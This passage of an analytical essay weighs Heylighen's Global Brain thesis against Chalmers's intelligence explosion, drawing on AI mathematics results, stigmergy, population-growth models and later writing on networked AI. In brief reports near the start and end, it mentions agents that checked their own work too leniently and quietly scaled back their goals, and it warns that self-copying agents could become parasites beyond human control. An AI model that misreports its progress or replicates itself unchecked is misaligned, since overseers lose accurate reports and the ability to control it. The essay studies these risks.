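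Similar problems occur outside AI research. *Into the Unknown* (2026) asked agents to write follow-ups to 15 papers from US national laboratories, in directions the original scientists had proposed. The agents checked their own work too leniently, rarely abandoned failing approaches and quietly scaled back their goals. Working longer did not reliably improve the results.

Neither study shows a permanent limit. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

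### Is AI research a closed system?

Heylighen has restated his case against self-improvement with language models in mind. He grants that an AI can make its own software more efficient, and that more computing power helps with well-structured problems such as proving theorems and writing code. But language models have already absorbed most of what people have written, so more training on the same material should improve them less and less. He also argues that an AI can't get far beyond the data in its memory by working on itself.

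This would be a good objection to an AI that only thought about itself, but an AI that does AI research also runs experiments. It can train a small model in a new way and measure whether the model improves, which requires chips and electricity but not a body. The result is information that wasn't in its memory.

Proof checkers supply a different kind of feedback, and AI has made great progress with their help. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open mathematical problems within a few months. On November 20 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, describe how OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and released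 results on 372 of them. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. Of the results, 42% came with a complete proof written for the proof checker Lean, and only 21% were counterexamples.

These results create a problem for Heylighen's fourth premise. If a proof checker counts as outside feedback, then an AI can get outside feedback from a program on the same computer. If it doesn't count, then a closed system can discover a great deal before it levels off. Either way, the premise no longer rules out large gains in mathematics or programming.

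Heylighen's argument has more force where nobody can check an answer by computation. In his example, statistics can show roughly where and when crime is likely, but no amount of intelligence can predict from them who will commit which crime, because the necessary data don't exist. In medicine the data may be obtainable, but someone has to run the trials. An AI could therefore become far better at improving software while its knowledge of people and diseases grew only as fast as new observations came in. This would be Chalmers's correlation obstacle. Chalmers thought that better designers could partly overcome it by creating other systems with the missing abilities, but those systems would still have to wait for trial results.

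## The Global Brain as the alternative

Heylighen's fifth premise is that the Global Brain already has what a stand-alone AI lacks, because it includes people, computers, databases, sensors and machines all over the world. For example, a medical trial requires patients, doctors, laboratories and measuring instruments as well as good ideas. The world as a whole has all of these, but no single AI does.

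### How a network could be intelligent

Web search shows how a network can contain knowledge that none of its members has. In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* (2007), Heylighen describes how people who find a useful page often link to it from pages of their own. Google's PageRank algorithm uses these links to estimate how important each page is, giving more weight to links from important pages. Most people who add a link aren't trying to help strangers search, but their combined links help the next person find useful pages. Heylighen compares this to learning in the brain, where connections grow stronger with successful use.

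In 2012 he argued that such a network has far more input and output than any single system, since billions of people and devices observe the world and act on it. The network also gains from every advance that helps stand-alone AI, because people can connect the better machines to it, so he expected the network to keep its lead. He compared the stand-alone AI to a mainframe, the large central computer of early computing, which doesn't help someone reach a colleague abroad however big it gets. He compared the network to the connected machines that carry email.

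The claim about the lead is almost true by definition. If the best AI is part of the network, the network can do whatever that AI can do. This leaves open how much the rest of the network adds. A grandmaster working with a top chess program is "ahead" of the program alone, but contributes very little.

Heylighen considered people essential to the network for now but allowed that they might become less so. If people largely dropped out, the Global Brain would be hard to tell apart from the machine superintelligence that Chalmers predicted.

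### Why he expects it to organise itself

Heylighen uses stigmergy to explain how billions of people with different aims could form an intelligent system. Stigmergy is a form of indirect cooperation that biologists first observed in termites. One agent changes the shared surroundings, and the change prompts others to act. An ant that finds food leaves a scented trail, and other ants follow it and make it stronger. On Wikipedia, one person writes a paragraph and another corrects it, though the two have never been in touch.

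Heylighen thinks selection favours this kind of cooperation. People resist actions that hinder them and support actions that help them, so helpful actions tend to last. Over time, shared surroundings come to guide the people who use them, as when dirt tracks turn into roads with lanes and traffic signals. He believes this avoids the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if they cooperated. With stigmergy, nobody has to foresee or intend the common benefit.

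This is too optimistic. Fishing crews also affect one another through shared surroundings, and each crew can profit by catching more until the fish are gone. Heylighen says unsustainable arrangements are eventually eliminated, but this can happen through the collapse of the fishery. His successful examples depend on deliberate management. City engineers plan traffic signals, and Wikipedia has administrators who lock pages and block vandals. He admitted in 2007 that the internet had grown too fast to develop efficient institutions, and that a valuable discovery published online would probably get buried.

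Heylighen foresaw some of what people would want from the web. In one of his examples, he wanted to invite leading researchers to a workshop and needed to find those who had written about globalization and evolution, cited a particular author, held a PhD and worked in a NATO country. He expected swarms of software agents to answer the request by following formal categories attached to web pages. Chatbots with web access can now handle requests like this, but they rely instead on large models that companies trained on the web's text, and each model belongs to one company.

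### A singularity in a different sense

Chalmers is right to call Heylighen a wholehearted sceptic if the singularity means an intelligence explosion. But five years earlier, Heylighen had written about a singularity around 2040, give or take a decade or two.

Heylighen was using "singularity" in its mathematical sense, for a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. Marcus Hutter, another contributor to the symposium, defines it similarly in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), as infinite change in something observable within a finite time. Heylighen gives the date little importance. He takes the infinity as a sign that extrapolation has broken down and that society is moving to a higher level of organisation, as life did when single cells first formed multicellular organisms. This transition does not require a machine to design a better machine, so someone can consistently expect it while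 doubting Chalmers's intelligence explosion.

Chalmers has some sympathy for the wider idea. He recalls once thinking that the convergence of all human history on a single point was crucial to the singularity, and says he was a little disappointed that this idea had disappeared from later discussions.

### Is collective growth fast enough?

Chalmers made the symposium's strongest objection to the Global Brain in a reply to the economist Robin Hanson rather than to Heylighen. Hanson had called Chalmers's conclusion too weak to be significant because human intelligence is growing anyway, with IQ scores rising by about three points per decade and culture continuing to develop. Chalmers replied that three points per decade comes to only 90 points in 300 years, which might produce AI+ levels of intelligence but not AI++. He granted that culture may be more powerful, but Hanson himself thought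 it had taken about 100,000 years to raise the intelligence of human communities by as much as the gap between mice and humans. Chalmers saw no reason to expect another such rise within centuries.

Heylighen's likely answer is that growth speeds up. His 2007 paper uses a model by Andrey Korotayev and colleagues, in which *N* is the number of people, *T* is the level of technology, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants:

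d*N*/d*t* = *a*(*bT* − *N*)*N*

d*T*/d*t* = *cNT*

In the first equation, the population grows towards *bT*, the number of people that technology can support. In the second, technology improves faster when there are more people to invent things and more technology to build on. If the population stays close to its limit, *N* is roughly *bT*, and the two equations reduce to d*N*/d*t* ≈ *cN*². The solution is *N* = 1/(*c*(*t*₀ − *t*)), which becomes infinite at time *t*₀.

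Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, so all future doublings together take only as long as the latest one. If growth follows this pattern, the slow pace of the past 100,000 years is a poor guide to the next hundred.

The model accounts for more than 99% of the variation in world population from 500 BC to 1962, but then families became smaller and it no longer fit the data. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extrapolated the same kind of curve and half-seriously predicted that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. The actual population on that date was a little over eight billion.

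Heylighen suggests that the growth has shifted from the number of people to their potential, because healthier and better-educated people innovate more. He concedes that this potential is hard to quantify, which makes it hard to check whether it is growing as the model requires. The good fit before 1962 doesn't show that it is, because that fit concerns the number of people, not their collective intelligence.

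A better way to rescue the model is to count AI systems as part of *N*. Companies can run more copies of an AI whenever they have more chips, so the number of inventors could again grow along with technology. But most of the acceleration would then come from machines improving the technology they run on, which is close to the process Chalmers described. His reply to Hanson is therefore a good objection to a network in which people do most of the thinking, but a weaker one to a network made up mainly of AIs.

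### What would count against the thesis?

Part of the appeal of the Global Brain comes from running together three claims:

- People collectively produced the knowledge from which AI is made.
- AI will continue to need people in order to make further progress.
- Intelligence belongs to the network and not to any of its parts.

The claim that AI's knowledge came from people is true of language models. Chalmers can accept it, because children learn from their teachers and sometimes surpass them. The claim that AI will continue to need people is a prediction that could turn out to be false.

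Giving the network all the credit is a bigger problem, because it can make the thesis untestable. Whenever an AI proves a theorem, someone can point to the people who wrote the textbooks, made the chips and posed the problem. By that standard, Einstein's intelligence belonged to the network too. Chalmers compares AI systems with individual humans, who depend on the same network, so reassigning the credit doesn't affect his conclusion. To be informative, the thesis has to make a prediction, such as that teams of people and machines will keep outperforming machines alone.

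Mathematics is a hard case for that prediction because AI already does well there. Suppose thousands of AI agents, all run by one company, together proved a famous conjecture. Their intelligence would be distributed, but across a network made almost entirely of machines. It is unclear whether such a group counts as a network or a stand-alone AI in Heylighen's contrast.

The source of the main idea would also matter. The proof would fit Heylighen's view if a mathematician had supplied that idea, but if the agents had needed only a statement of the problem, he would have to explain what the rest of the network had added beyond the knowledge they were trained on.

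Forecasting would be a better test because it is closer to the uncertain, real-world problems on which Heylighen expects AI to struggle. Researchers could put the same questions to a team of people, a team of AI systems and a mixed team. If the mixed team kept making the best forecasts as the AI improved, that would support Heylighen's view that combining people and AI is what matters. The claim that AI will continue to need people would look much weaker if adding them stopped improving the forecasts.

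### Who else has made the argument

Chalmers's reply remains the most substantial direct response to Heylighen's paper. Some later works mention the paper only in passing. *Theory of Cognitive Relativity* (2018) cites "Heylighen & Apostel 2012" for the point that a disembodied brain perceives differently from an embodied one. "Apostel" apparently comes from the name of Heylighen's research centre, the Center Leo Apostel.

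Other writers have made similar arguments without responding to Heylighen. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) also likens neural networks to a brain in a vat, because they take in data passively and have no body to act with. The AI researcher François Chollet came closer to the Global Brain in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that most human intelligence lies in civilisation rather than in the brain, so no individual mind could design a much greater one by itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the intelligence-explosion idea, replied that brains matter a great deal too, since a chimpanzee raised in human civilisation doesn't learn to do science. This reply also counts against Heylighen, because access to the network doesn't explain why some of its members can do so much more with it than others.

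Veitas and Weinbaum (2014), in *A World of Views*, are better described as colleagues of Heylighen developing a shared idea, since Weinbaum had written a working paper for Heylighen's Global Brain Institute. They treat the singularity as a long process of "intelligence expansion" that began when humans first made tools, and expect it to involve many kinds of agents. They worry more than Heylighen did in 2007 about the dangers of a tightly connected world, where a rumour can crash financial markets and a local outbreak can become a pandemic. They recommend many small, independent experiments, so that one failure does little damage and others can copy a success.

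The most detailed recent treatment of the idea is by the philosopher Susan Schneider. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2026), she argues that increasingly capable AI systems will link up with apps, search engines and sensors across the internet, and that people will become part of the resulting system. They won't need brain implants, because someone scrolling through social media already supplies data to algorithms that then change what they see and believe. She thinks a global brain may exist already, or will probably exist within five to ten years. She doesn't cite Heylighen's 2012 paper, but she cites a 1997 essay of his as an example of an older, utopian view.

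Schneider's main disagreement with that older view is about control. Competing companies and governments build AI services separately, and the services interact in ways nobody designed, so making each one safe may not make the whole safe. No company or government has authority over the whole, and even experts may be unable to tell where one system ends and another begins. She mentions an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI agents, playing simulated hide-and-seek, stockpiled objects to gain an advantage over each other. Agents may well organise themselves, but not necessarily for the common benefit Heylighen has in mind. Schneider also draws a different lesson from multicellular life, Heylighen's own example of a higher level of organisation. When cells join to form an organism, the organism becomes more efficient but the cells lose much of their freedom, and people in a global brain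 could lose theirs in the same way.

Researchers at AI companies now take a related possibility seriously. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that human-level general intelligence might first appear in a group of AI agents with complementary skills, even if no single agent has it. This supports Heylighen's emphasis on networks but not his emphasis on people, because the agents are machines.

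Heylighen's position has changed less than the technology has. His 2026 paper calls the growth of collective intelligence "the more likely development" and says that people and AI would make up for each other's limitations. People would gather new knowledge by acting on the world, with help from AI, robots, satellites, microscopes and telescopes. He adds that people and AI will cooperate better the more closely their values match.

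Heylighen has also become more cautious about self-organisation. He warns against giving AI agents the power to copy themselves. If the copies varied, selection could favour those that spread fastest, and an agent might become a parasite that competes with people for electricity. In 2007 he had relied on variation and selection to make the network cooperative. He now accepts that the same process could turn part of the network against the people in it, unless selection favours what people find useful.
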